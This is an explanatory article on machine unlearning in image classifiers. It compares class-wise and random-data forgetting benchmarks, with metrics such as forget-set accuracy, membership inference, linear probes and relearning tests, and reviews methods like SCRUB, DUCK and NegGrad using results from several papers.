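# Class-wise and random-data forgetting in machine unlearning: the two benchmark tasks and the criteria for success

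## Machine unlearning and how an experiment on it is set up

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. The examples to remove form the *forget set*, and the training examples the model should keep form the *retain set*. Deleting records from a database doesn't change a model already trained on them, because what the model learned is stored in its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, so an unlearning method has to change those numbers. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the work since then has used image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

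Privacy law is the usual reason for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and California has a similar law, though Mercuri and colleagues find the rules unclear on how unlearning should work in practice. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) give other reasons to remove data, which may be outdated, mislabeled, poisoned by an attacker, or harmfully biased. They argue that what counts as success depends on the reason for removal. After a privacy request, the model should make as many errors on the forget set as a model never trained on it. If the labels in the forget set reflect a bias, the model should never reproduce them, so more errors are better.

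The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. This *retrained model* cannot carry any influence of the forget set, so researchers use it as the reference for correct forgetting. But retraining is slow. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining a small image classifier took about 43 minutes, while three shortcuts took 39 minutes, two and a half minutes and 20 seconds. A single 43-minute run is manageable, but large models can take weeks to train and cost millions of dollars, and the retraining would have to be repeated as new deletion requests arrive.

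### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data end in two different models. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare distributions of models. Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Write $\Theta_R$ for the random model that training on $R$ produces, $\Theta'$ for the model that the unlearning method returns, and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ for the distribution of a random model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define *exact unlearning* by the condition

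$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

for every training set and every forget set within it. *Approximate unlearning* allows a gap. One picks a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and requires

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau .$$

A popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

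$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta ,$$

and the same inequality with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no property of the model can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round.

Exact unlearning can be done by retraining only part of a system. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model for its shard. However, the owner has to plan for this before training, and most methods compared in the image benchmarks are approximate and start from an ordinary trained model.

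Xue and colleagues also separate closeness in parameters from closeness in behaviour, meaning similar outputs on relevant inputs. The image benchmarks test behaviour, but only through a few accuracies averaged over a few runs. Matching accuracies do not establish that the distributions match. For example, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that one simple method produced 100% error on a forgotten class, as retraining did, yet the network relearned the class very quickly when they showed it the images again. They concluded that the information had stayed in the parameters.

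Kurmanji and colleagues cite two objections to using a retrained model as the reference. The first is based on a proof that training on two datasets with no example in common can give almost identical parameters, so reaching the "right" parameters is not evidence of forgetting. The second is that retraining under slightly different settings gives different models, so a method may score worse because it doesn't match one particular retrained model. Both objections have some force, but no other reference is as clearly free of the forget set's influence.

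### One experiment from start to finish

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) follow the usual procedure in *Go Beyond Your Means*. They train a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The trained network, called the *original model*, correctly classifies about 82% of the *test set*, a set of images not used in training.

Next they choose the forget set. In one version it holds 5,000 training images drawn at random, and in the other it holds every training image of one class. The remaining training images are the retain set. Some studies add a fourth group. The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (2024), for example, gives each method a validation set from the same distribution as the training data and keeps the test set for the final measurement.

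The unlearning method then starts from the original model's parameters and changes them for at most 30 epochs (passes over the data), ending sooner if accuracy on the forget set falls to a preset target. Finally the researchers measure accuracy on all three sets. They repeat everything for three random draws, or three different classes, and average. For randomly drawn images, some of the results in percent were:

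| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4 | 96.1 | 82.0 |
| Retrained | 82.1 | 99.9 | 82.6 |
| DUCK | 81.7 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| NegGrad | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 96.3 | 96.1 | 82.0 |

The original model's accuracy is 14 points higher on the forget set than on the test set, because it trained on the forget-set images. The retrained model did not train on them, so the gap disappears. DUCK comes close to the retrained model on both sets. NegGrad also lowers accuracy on the forget set, but it does so by damaging the whole model, which loses more than 17 points on the test set. NegGrad+ keeps all of its test accuracy but forgets nothing. Measuring accuracy on only one of the two sets would make one of these failures look like a success.

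Accuracy on the retained data matters less. Shamsian and colleagues advise against ranking methods by it because it resembles training accuracy, which a model can raise by memorising its training examples.

The absolute numbers in such tables vary between papers, even for the same model and dataset. Jia and colleagues also use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and their retrained model reaches 94% accuracy on the test set. A row labelled "Retrain" is also not always the reference. Shamsian and colleagues designed their main experiments for the case where most of the training data is no longer available, so on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, they retrain on only 10,000 images. The resulting model gets under 6% of the test set right. They include it for completeness and call it an inappropriate baseline in that setting.

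### The methods that recur

Many papers use the same methods, including some of the oldest. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) still has fine-tuning, NegGrad and NegGrad+ among its baselines. Several descriptions below mention the *gradient*, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest. The loss is the measure of error that training lowers.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, often in larger steps than before. It relies on the tendency of networks to lose accuracy on material that has dropped out of training.
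- NegGrad, or gradient ascent, is training in reverse: each step raises the loss on the forget set. NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time, to limit the damage.
- The random-label method gives each image in the forget set a label picked at random and continues training. Golatkar and colleagues do this on the whole training set, while other researchers use the forget set only.
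- SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, keeps the original model as a fixed "teacher" and modifies a copy of it, the "student". One epoch drives the student's output probabilities away from the teacher's on the forget set, and the next draws them back towards the teacher's, and towards the correct labels, on the retain set.
- SSD comes from *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023). It uses Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the outputs depend on each parameter, to find the parameters tied to the forget set, and then shrinks them.
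- DUCK, by Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues (2023), in *DUCK*, works on the network's internal representation of each image. It computes the average representation of every class and moves each forget image towards the nearest average that belongs to a wrong class. Ordinary training on the retain set runs alongside.
- SCAR resembles DUCK but uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a class is spread. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) adds that SCAR preserves the rest of the model's knowledge through distillation (training it to reproduce earlier outputs) or ordinary training.
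- GDR-GMA looks for conflict between the average gradient on a batch of forget images and the average gradient on a batch of retain images. It removes the conflict by projection and adjusts the size of the steps as it goes.
- OrthoGrad, the method of Shamsian and colleagues, applies a stricter version of this idea to each retain image separately. If $g_u$ is the forget gradient and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the gradients of the $k$ retain images in a batch, it uses $g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \sum_i \langle g_u, q_i \rangle q_i$. A small step along $g_u^{\perp}$ leaves the loss on each of those images almost unchanged. The full method also mixes in some ordinary training on the retain set.

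### Where the two tasks come from

Golatkar and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on the faces of ten celebrities. The two tasks were to make a network forget an entire class and to make it forget a hundred images from one class. The first task, class-wise forgetting, is still used almost unchanged, but the second has developed into random-data forgetting.

Jia and colleagues gave the two tasks the names now most common. In *class-wise forgetting*, the forget set is all the training data of one class. In *random data forgetting*, it is a random sample from all classes; they used 10% of the training set. Cotogni and colleagues call the same tasks *class removal* and *homogeneous removal*. In their examples, a social media platform might need class removal to purge a category of content from its moderation model after the rules change, and a hospital might need homogeneous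 removal to drop from its prediction model the records of individual patients who withdraw their data. Kurmanji and colleagues label their experiments "class" and "selective" unlearning.

Forgetting a hundred images from one class is a different problem from forgetting a random sample of all classes. A random sample from the whole training set has roughly the same mix of classes as the test set, so a model that never saw the sample should do about equally well on both. A sample from one class may be harder or easier than average. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Golatkar and colleagues, the retrained model misclassified 19.3% of the hundred removed images and 14.6% of the test set. Some of that gap may be noise because there were so few images, but the gap was about the same size for the celebrity faces (15.3% against 10.3%). In both experiments, overall test accuracy would have been a poor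 target for accuracy on the removed images.

### Two meanings of "UA"

Papers on both tasks report "unlearning accuracy" (UA), but they define it in two opposite ways. Jia and colleagues use it for the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong, or one minus accuracy, while Shamsian and colleagues use it for accuracy on the forget set. For random-data forgetting on CIFAR-10, the retrained model's UA is 5.4% in the first paper and 82.1% in the second. The 5.4% is equivalent to an accuracy of 94.6%, and most of the remaining gap comes from the better classifier that Jia and colleagues started with.

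From here on, *unlearn accuracy* means the share of the forget set that the model still classifies correctly. As Jia and colleagues stress, the best value under either convention is the retrained model's, so moving past that value is not an improvement.

### Membership inference

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer is right. A *membership inference attack* uses more of the model's output to guess whether a given example was in the training data. The basic version works because models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. The attacker takes some images known to be in the training data and some known not to be, finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups, and applies that cut-off to the images being tested. If unlearning worked, the attack should give the same results on the forget set as it would with a retrained model.

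Even after successful unlearning, the attacker may classify many forget images as training data. Jia and colleagues report the share of the forget set that their attack labels as non-training data. For the retrained model, this share is 100% in class-wise forgetting but only 13% in random-data forgetting. The retrained model was not trained on any of the forget images, but in random-data forgetting it learned their classes from other images. It therefore classifies most of them confidently, and a crude attack treats that confidence as a sign of membership. A method that scored 100% in random-data forgetting would be far from the retrained model's 13%.

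Attack scores also have to be read differently from paper to paper. In the SSD paper's table for one class of CIFAR-20, the attack score falls from 90% for the original model to 9% for the retrained one, so a low score there is a sign of forgetting. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses a scale on which 50 corresponds to random guessing. When the forget set is 1% of the training data, a stronger attack scores 76 on the original model and 50 on the retrained one.

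Too much forgetting can reveal which examples were removed. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that a conspicuously bad result on one image may reveal that somebody asked for its removal. Golatkar and colleagues saw a similar problem with random labels, which left the network's confidence on the forgotten images concentrated near chance, unlike that of a network never trained on them. More unlearning also does not always give more protection. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tracked the attack through each epoch of SCRUB, and in one run its accuracy immediately fell to the level of guessing, then gradually rose as unlearning continued. Shamsian and colleagues warn that an attack may also fail because the network has lost its general ability along with the forget set, so they advise reading the attack score together with the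 accuracies.

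## Forgetting a whole class

In class-wise forgetting, the experimenter picks a class $f$ and the labels determine the forget set. If the training set $D$ consists of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, then

$$F = \{(x_i, y_i) \in D : y_i = f\} .$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so forgetting the automobile class removes a tenth of the training data. To forget several classes at once, researchers put all the training images from those classes into $F$.

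The experimenter still has to decide which classes to remove and how many. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, remove each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn to see how much the result depends on the class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, remove one or three classes from CIFAR-10 and up to 20 of the 200 in Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* removes up to 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

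The test set contains images of the forgotten class too. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* therefore splits it into test images of the forgotten classes and test images of the remaining ones, which gives four accuracies instead of three. These are some of its results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes:

| Model | Forgotten classes, training images | Forgotten classes, test images | Remaining classes, training images | Remaining classes, test images |
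|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 10.5 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 1.1 | 67.3 | 65.7 |
| NegGrad | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

For the forgotten classes, the training and test columns are almost the same. The task is to remove the model's ability to recognise a class, and a model that can no longer recognise the class in its training images generally can't recognise it in new ones either. DUCK and NegGrad look equally good on the forgotten classes, but the last column shows that NegGrad has made the model unusable.

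### Why the retrained model scores 0%

The retrained model gets none of the forgotten images right, on either set, and the reason lies in the last layer of the network. The earlier layers, together called the *encoder*, turn an image into a list of numbers $z$, its *features*. The last layer, or *head*, then computes a score for each class $c$, called a *logit*:

$$w_c \cdot z + b_c .$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest logit. Training converts the logits into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to one and lowers the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

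For any image whose label is not $f$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b_f$ is $p_f$, which is always positive, so a training step on that image lowers $b_f$. Every image in the retain set is of this kind, so nothing pushes the score for $f$ up. By the end of training, the model still has an output for "automobile" but gives that label almost no probability on any image.

The 0% therefore shows only that the retrained network never labels automobiles correctly. Its encoder may still separate them from other things quite well. Researchers know this target without retraining a model, so Shamsian and colleagues, for example, can end a run once accuracy on the class drops below 1%.

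### What happens to an unsplit test set

Shamsian and colleagues leave the test set whole. That changes what test accuracy means, because a model that has forgotten a class perfectly must get every test image of that class wrong. With $K$ classes of equal size, $k$ of them forgotten, test accuracy on everything is

$$A_{\text{all}} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) A_{\text{remaining}} + \frac{k}{K}\, A_{\text{forgotten}} .$$

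The original CIFAR-10 model scores 81.97%. If a method removed one class completely and left accuracy on the other nine at 81.97%, $A_{\text{all}}$ would be $0.9 \times 81.97 = 73.8\%$. The retrained model scores 74.22%, or about 82.5% on the nine remaining classes. Its test accuracy is nearly eight points lower than the original model's, but it is just as good on the classes it is still supposed to recognise.

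The same correction changes the results for the other methods. With only 5,000 retained images, OrthoGrad ended at 74.9% on the whole test set and SCRUB at 64.7%. Dividing by 0.9 gives roughly 83% and 72% on the remaining classes, so OrthoGrad did no visible harm and SCRUB lowered accuracy by about ten points. Fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on the whole test set, 82.9%, but it still recognised 94% of the forget set. Measuring accuracy on the whole test set therefore favours methods that fail to forget, as does any combined score that counts the whole fall from 81.97% as damage.

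The size of the effect depends on the forgotten classes' share of the test set. For one ImageNet class in 1,000, it is at most a tenth of a point. It is again large for the 100 classes in the table above, where the retrained model's 75.6% on the remaining classes would become 68.0% on the whole test set. The effect also depends on how well the original model recognised the forgotten class. Removing a CIFAR-10 class lowers accuracy on the whole test set by nine points if the model recognised that class 90% of the time, and by six and a half if it did so 65% of the time. Retraining without a class also slightly raises accuracy on the remaining classes, because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes rose from 94.0% to 94.7% when they retrained without one class, and to 95.4% without three.

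When a paper doesn't specify which test set it used, readers can sometimes infer it from the reported accuracy. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.64% test accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model retrained without one class. Such a model could not score above 90% on the full test set, so the figure must cover only the nine remaining classes.

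### Getting to 0% by blocking the output

It is possible to reach 0% without unlearning anything. One adds a line of code that sets the logit of the forgotten class to minus infinity. The model then never gives that answer, and the probability it used to assign to $f$ goes to the other classes in proportion:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(f \mid x)} \qquad \text{for } y \neq f .$$

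This takes no training and no retained data. Accuracy on the remaining classes cannot fall, because only predictions of $f$ change, and those were already wrong for images of the remaining classes. The network's parameters are unchanged, so deleting the line fully restores the class.

Jeon and colleagues built a version, called *head distillation*, that puts the block in the model's parameters. They froze the encoder of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its head, a single layer, to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. This took 6.2 seconds, between 30 and 60 times faster than the five established methods they compared it with. All six methods reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack and second closest on a measure of distance between output probabilities.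 Its test accuracy was comparable. They meant it as a warning about the tests, because a procedure that leaves the encoder unchanged had beaten methods proposed as serious ways to unlearn.

Ordinary methods can take the same short cut. Gao and colleagues ran seven of them twice on CIFAR-10, once letting them change the whole network and once only the last layer. When limited to the last layer, every method reduced accuracy on a single forgotten class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other nine above 93%. Fine-tuning did better this way than when it could change the whole network, which left accuracy on the forgotten class at 47.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, changing only the last layer worked slightly less well. SCRUB, for example, left accuracy on the forgotten class at 5%.

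They also have an argument for why so little needs to change. In a classifier trained until its training error is close to zero, the features of each class gather tightly around their average $\mu_k$, the averages spread out as far from each other as they can, and the weight vector $w_k$ lines up with $\mu_k$. This pattern goes by the name *neural collapse*. Assume that it holds exactly and that the features stay fixed during unlearning. Gao and colleagues prove that the NegGrad objective then leads to

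$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k \quad \text{for the forgotten class}, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha \mu_i + \beta \mu_k \quad \text{for the others},$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An image of the forgotten class has features $\mu_k$, which now point in exactly the opposite direction to $w_k$. All the other weight vectors are at a smaller angle to it, so a model that picks the class by direction never picks $k$. The method has flipped one vector and nudged the rest, and $\mu_k$ is where it always was. Real networks satisfy the assumptions only roughly, but the measurements agree with the picture: after unlearning, the weights of the remaining classes were still lined up with their averages, and those of the forgotten class were not.

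Lowering the term $b_f$ is an even simpler way to suppress the forgotten class. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, removed the cat class from a small five-layer network and found that several methods had made $b_f$ strongly negative, while the structure of the forgotten class survived in the deeper layers. Retraining also lowers $b_f$, as the derivative above shows, so a negative value is not suspicious on its own. Hatami and colleagues accept that such a shift need not harm the network. It becomes a problem when a method relies on it instead of changing the features.

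Their own method, DAMP, leaves these terms alone and edits the weights in a single calculation, without any training. At each layer they compute the average input for every class. They take the average of the forgotten class and subtract whatever part of it a combination of the other classes' averages can reproduce. What is left, scaled to length one, is a direction $q$ that only the forgotten class uses, and they make the next layer less sensitive to it:

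$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, q q^{\top}) .$$

The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger in deep layers, because early layers mostly learn simple features that all classes share. Hatami and colleagues claim only that the result is closer to retraining than the results of "some of the prior methods".

### Where the forgotten images go

A model that can't predict "automobile" must assign images of automobiles to other classes. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) examined the mistakes retrained models make. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles classifies most automobiles as trucks. They argue that this pattern comes from similarities in the data rather than the particular network, and that an unlearning method that produces different mistakes can therefore be distinguished from retraining.

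They built a test on this, which works as follows for automobiles:

1. For each remaining class, say trucks, record the model's logit for "truck" on test images of all the remaining classes. Train a simple classifier to tell trucks from everything else using that single number.
2. Run this classifier on the test images of automobiles and count the share that pass as trucks.
3. Do this for several retrained models (three, in the main experiments). The remaining class with the highest average share is the forgotten class's *nearest neighbour*.
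4. Repeat the count for the unlearned model and compare it with the retrained ones.

The retrained models classify 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. Fine-tuning comes fairly close, at 76.7%. SCAR gives 56.1%, random labels 35.2%, NegGrad 17.1% and SCRUB 9.7%. SalUn, a refinement of the random-label method that changes only the parameters most important for the forget set, gives 6.5%. The gaps are similar on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the nearest neighbour of 8 is 3, and on CIFAR-100, where the nearest neighbour of the beaver is the shrew.

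Random labels teach the network to spread automobiles over all the other classes. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs away from those of the original model, whose second choice for an automobile was presumably a truck. Both methods reach 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, but they score low because they avoid classifying automobiles as trucks, the mistake that a model trained without automobiles would naturally make. An ordinary membership inference attack barely detects this difference. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, SalUn scores 96 on such an attack and the retrained model scores 100.

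Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call their test a *class membership inference attack*. In their setting, an adversary receives the name of a class and either an unlearned or a retrained model, and has to guess whether the class was in the training data. The percentages above measure how far a model's behaviour is from a retrained model's, not how often the adversary guesses correctly. The adversary learns that somebody removed the class, but not what any particular image looked like.

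The same work explains why masking the output is not a perfect imitation of retraining. The masked probabilities $\tilde p$ keep the original proportions between the other classes, but retrained models lean more strongly towards similar classes than that. The method proposed there, TREW, therefore trains the network towards a tilted version,

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \tilde p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_y},$$

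where $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the forgotten class (the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors in the last layer) and $\beta$ is fixed at 10. With TREW 83.6% of automobiles pass as trucks. It also does comparatively well on a stronger attack that tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones and would be right half the time if they were indistinguishable. The attack is right 71% of the time on TREW, 72% on SCRUB and 97.5% on SalUn. But TREW's training target is itself a set of outputs, and a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers of the network does almost as well on the nearest-neighbour test. A good score there says little about the features.

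### What the encoder still contains

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* compares encoders' features using a measure called *centered kernel alignment*. To compute it, one runs the same images through two networks, finds which pairs of images have similar features in each network, and measures how well the two patterns agree, with 100% meaning complete agreement. After forgetting 100 random ImageNet classes, every unlearned model tested was closer to the original model than to the retrained one. Some, including those produced by random labels and SalUn, were far from both, but these had also lost most of their accuracy on the remaining classes.

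This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the original and retrained models are themselves 88% similar. ImageNet has so many related classes that removing 100 at random hardly changes what the encoder needs to represent, so an unlearned model has little room to be closer to one of these models than to the other. On Office-Home, a separate collection of pictures of everyday objects, the original model is 89.8% similar to the retrained one, and DUCK's is 90.7% similar. DUCK moved the model in the right direction by less than a point, out of only about ten possible.

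The researchers saw the problem and designed a harder version. They remove the ImageNet classes most similar to those in a second dataset, then compare the encoders on that dataset. No classes similar to the forgotten ones remain, so the retrained encoder differs from the original. They tested DUCK and *pseudo-labelling*, which trains the network to assign each forgotten image to the most likely of the remaining classes. As they raised the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, both methods still scored well on accuracy, but their feature scores dropped. This is better evidence that the methods leave the encoder unchanged.

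Jeon and colleagues put a number on the remaining information. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. The *mutual information* $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ measures how much the features reveal about $Y$. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to layer $\ell$, reset the layers after it, and train those to tell forgotten images from retained ones. They add up the differences between a model and the retrained one over the layers and divide by the same sum for the original model:

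$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \big( I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}}; Y) \big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big( I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}}; Y) \big)} .$$

The index is 0 for a model with as much information as the retrained model and 1 for a model with as much as the original. It is negative if the method removed more information than retraining would. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it uses the original encoder.

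When one CIFAR-10 class is forgotten, SalUn has an index of 0.94, random labels 0.83, fine-tuning 0.67 and NegGrad 0.33. SCRUB has an index of −0.06, practically the same as retraining. All five methods classified less than 0.1% of the forgotten class's training images correctly. On ImageNet, with five forgotten classes, fine-tuning falls to 0.10 and SCRUB rises to 0.52. The order of these two methods reverses between datasets, so the CIFAR-10 result alone isn't enough to call either of them thorough.

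A simpler way to ask the same question is to train a new head on the frozen encoder and see whether it can recognise the class. With a single linear layer as the head this is a *linear probe*. Gao and colleagues trained probes on the full training set, forgotten class included. For one CIFAR-10 class, with all results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class, own head | Accuracy on the forgotten class, probe |
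|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 |

A model that never trained on automobiles still reaches 77.4% probe accuracy on them, because features that help recognise trucks and ships also help recognise automobiles. The trace left by unlearning with random labels is therefore the 15-point difference between that baseline and its 92.5%. By this measure, SCRUB and NegGrad+ leave no trace. In another run with random labels, Gao and colleagues tracked the network's own accuracy and the probe's accuracy while the network forgot aeroplanes. The network's accuracy on aeroplanes fell to almost zero within the first few steps, while the probe's barely changed throughout the run. Stopping such a run at 0% or extending it would have made little difference to the features.

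On CIFAR-100, by contrast, a probe on the retrained model gets 85.2% of the forgotten class right, more than on the original model (75.0%) or any of the unlearned ones. If the reference for the probe were 0%, every method on that dataset would appear to retain hidden knowledge of the class, and the retrained model would appear to retain the most. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes removed, the retrained model's score is only 30.4%, and all the unlearned models are well above it, between about 55% and 64%.

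The reference also depends on how much data the new head gets. When Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, the retrained model reached at most 41%, while random labels and SalUn exceeded 82%. The gap was more than 40 points, compared with 15 when the heads were trained on the full data. Good features let a head learn a class from few examples, so the small sample is probably the more sensitive test.

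To prevent methods from forgetting a class by changing only the last layer, Gao and colleagues propose replacing each class's weights in that layer with the average of its features, so that the head cannot change independently of the encoder. Forgetting then becomes harder. The random-label method, which had reduced accuracy on the class to 0%, now leaves it at 80.7%. The new head works best with UNSIR, which first damages the network with noise designed to raise the error on the class and then repairs it by training on the retain set. This combination has an output accuracy of 12.9% on the class, and a probe recovers 31.2%.

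They count this as a success because it is far below the retrained model's 77.4%. They say all their combinations get below that figure, but random labels and SalUn don't on CIFAR-10. Scoring below the retrained model is a different goal from imitating it. A lower score is better if the purpose is to make the class hard to recover, but it is a drawback for privacy, because an encoder that is worse at automobiles than one that never trained on them stands out.

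### Relearning the class

Golatkar and colleagues had already noticed that a network can relearn a forgotten class very fast when it is retrained on the images. But this test and the probes both train on labelled images of the class, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from those images rather than from what the network retained. Dehghani and colleagues avoided this problem by relearning a class without any images.

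The method uses only the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class. It generates random feature vectors, hundreds of thousands per class, and feeds them directly into the head. For each remaining class, it keeps the vectors that the head assigns to that class most confidently, with that label. It also keeps the vectors assigned least confidently, which lie close to the borders between classes, and relabels them as the forgotten class. It then retrains the head on both sets without changing the encoder.

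The procedure seems too crude to work. Their explanation is that the invented vectors need not resemble real ones. One training step on vectors $s$ labelled $f$ changes the lead of class $f$ over a remaining class $j$, on a real feature vector $z$, by

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[ (1 - p_f(s) + p_j(s))\, s \big] \cdot z ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the factor in round brackets is close to 1, this is positive on average whenever the mean of the invented vectors and the mean of the real ones point in broadly the same direction. The argument covers one step and half of the training data, so it shows why recovery is possible but doesn't predict how much there will be.

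On CIFAR-10, a few adjustments to the head, made without any examples, raise the retrained model's accuracy on a class it never trained on from 0% to an average of 32.7%. The figure ranges from 12% to 54% across the ten classes. The 32.7% average is the background level, and several methods end far above it. DELETE, a recent distillation-based method, goes from 0% to 95.2%, matching the original model, and loses about four points on the other classes. SalUn reaches 80.9% and random labels 71.6%. SCRUB (33.2%) and fine-tuning (32.0%) are at the background level, and NegGrad+ is below it at 23.1%.

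Dehghani and colleagues note that recovery shows that the features can still separate the class from the rest, not that the network memorised its training images. Only the excess over the retrained model's recovery points to earlier training on the class. There is little excess on Tiny-ImageNet, where the retrained model recovers to 39.4% on average and eight of the ten methods recover less than that. Their summary table gives each method's largest excess for any class, which is positive for all ten even on Tiny-ImageNet, so that column alone makes the methods look worse than they are.

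A failure to relearn proves even less. A model that had forgotten five CIFAR-100 classes through DELETE stayed at 0% under the test with invented vectors, but an older attack that uses five real images per class brought it back to 39%.

These studies used many of the same methods on the same network and dataset, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so it is possible to put their results side by side:

| Model | Information index (Jeon and colleagues) | Probe accuracy, % (Gao and colleagues) | Accuracy after relearning, % (Dehghani and colleagues) | Automobiles passing as trucks, % (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues) |
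|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 32.7 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 89.7 | 32.0 | 76.7 |
| Random labels | 0.83 | 92.5 | 71.6 | 35.2 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 6.5 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 74.8 | 33.2 | 9.7 |

Each team ran the methods with its own settings, and not every run had reached 0%. Fine-tuning still recognised 48% of the class in the probe study, and random labels 13% in the relearning study. Comparing methods within a column is therefore safer than comparing results across columns. Even so, random labels and SalUn are far from the retrained model in all four columns. SCRUB matches the retrained model on the features but fails badly on which classes the images are assigned to. Fine-tuning does roughly the opposite, except that its features are hard to exploit without real images. There doesn't seem to be a single "trace" that all these tests measure with varying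 precision.

### When it is enough that the class never appears

One can object that the task does not require the features to change. Gao and colleagues themselves list removing classes from a classifier among the uses of unlearning outside privacy. A platform that drops a category from its moderation rules, as in the example of Cotogni and colleagues, needs a model that stops giving that label. The same is true when a shop stops selling a type of product or a label turns out to be badly defined. As long as the owner keeps the model on its own servers and returns only the answers, it does not matter what the encoder could do with a different head. Blocking the output is then the best method available, because it is immediate, does not reduce accuracy on the other classes and can be undone if the rules change back.

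The owner has to check which labels the forgotten class's images now receive, since a model blocked from giving one label will give the next most likely one. A moderation model that can no longer answer "gambling" could start to label the same posts "fraud", which is worse. Neither 0% accuracy on the forgotten class nor full accuracy on the remaining ones would reveal this.

Face recognition is a harder case because each class is a person. Blocking the class is enough if someone asks a service to stop naming them in photographs, but not if they ask for their data to have no further influence on the model, because the encoder that their pictures helped to train is still in use.

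The reply also fails once people other than the model's owner have its parameters. Jeon and colleagues point to openly released models, which many people download and adapt. Any of these people can train a new head, and the relearning results show that for some of these methods they can do it without any images of the class.

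## Forgetting randomly chosen training points

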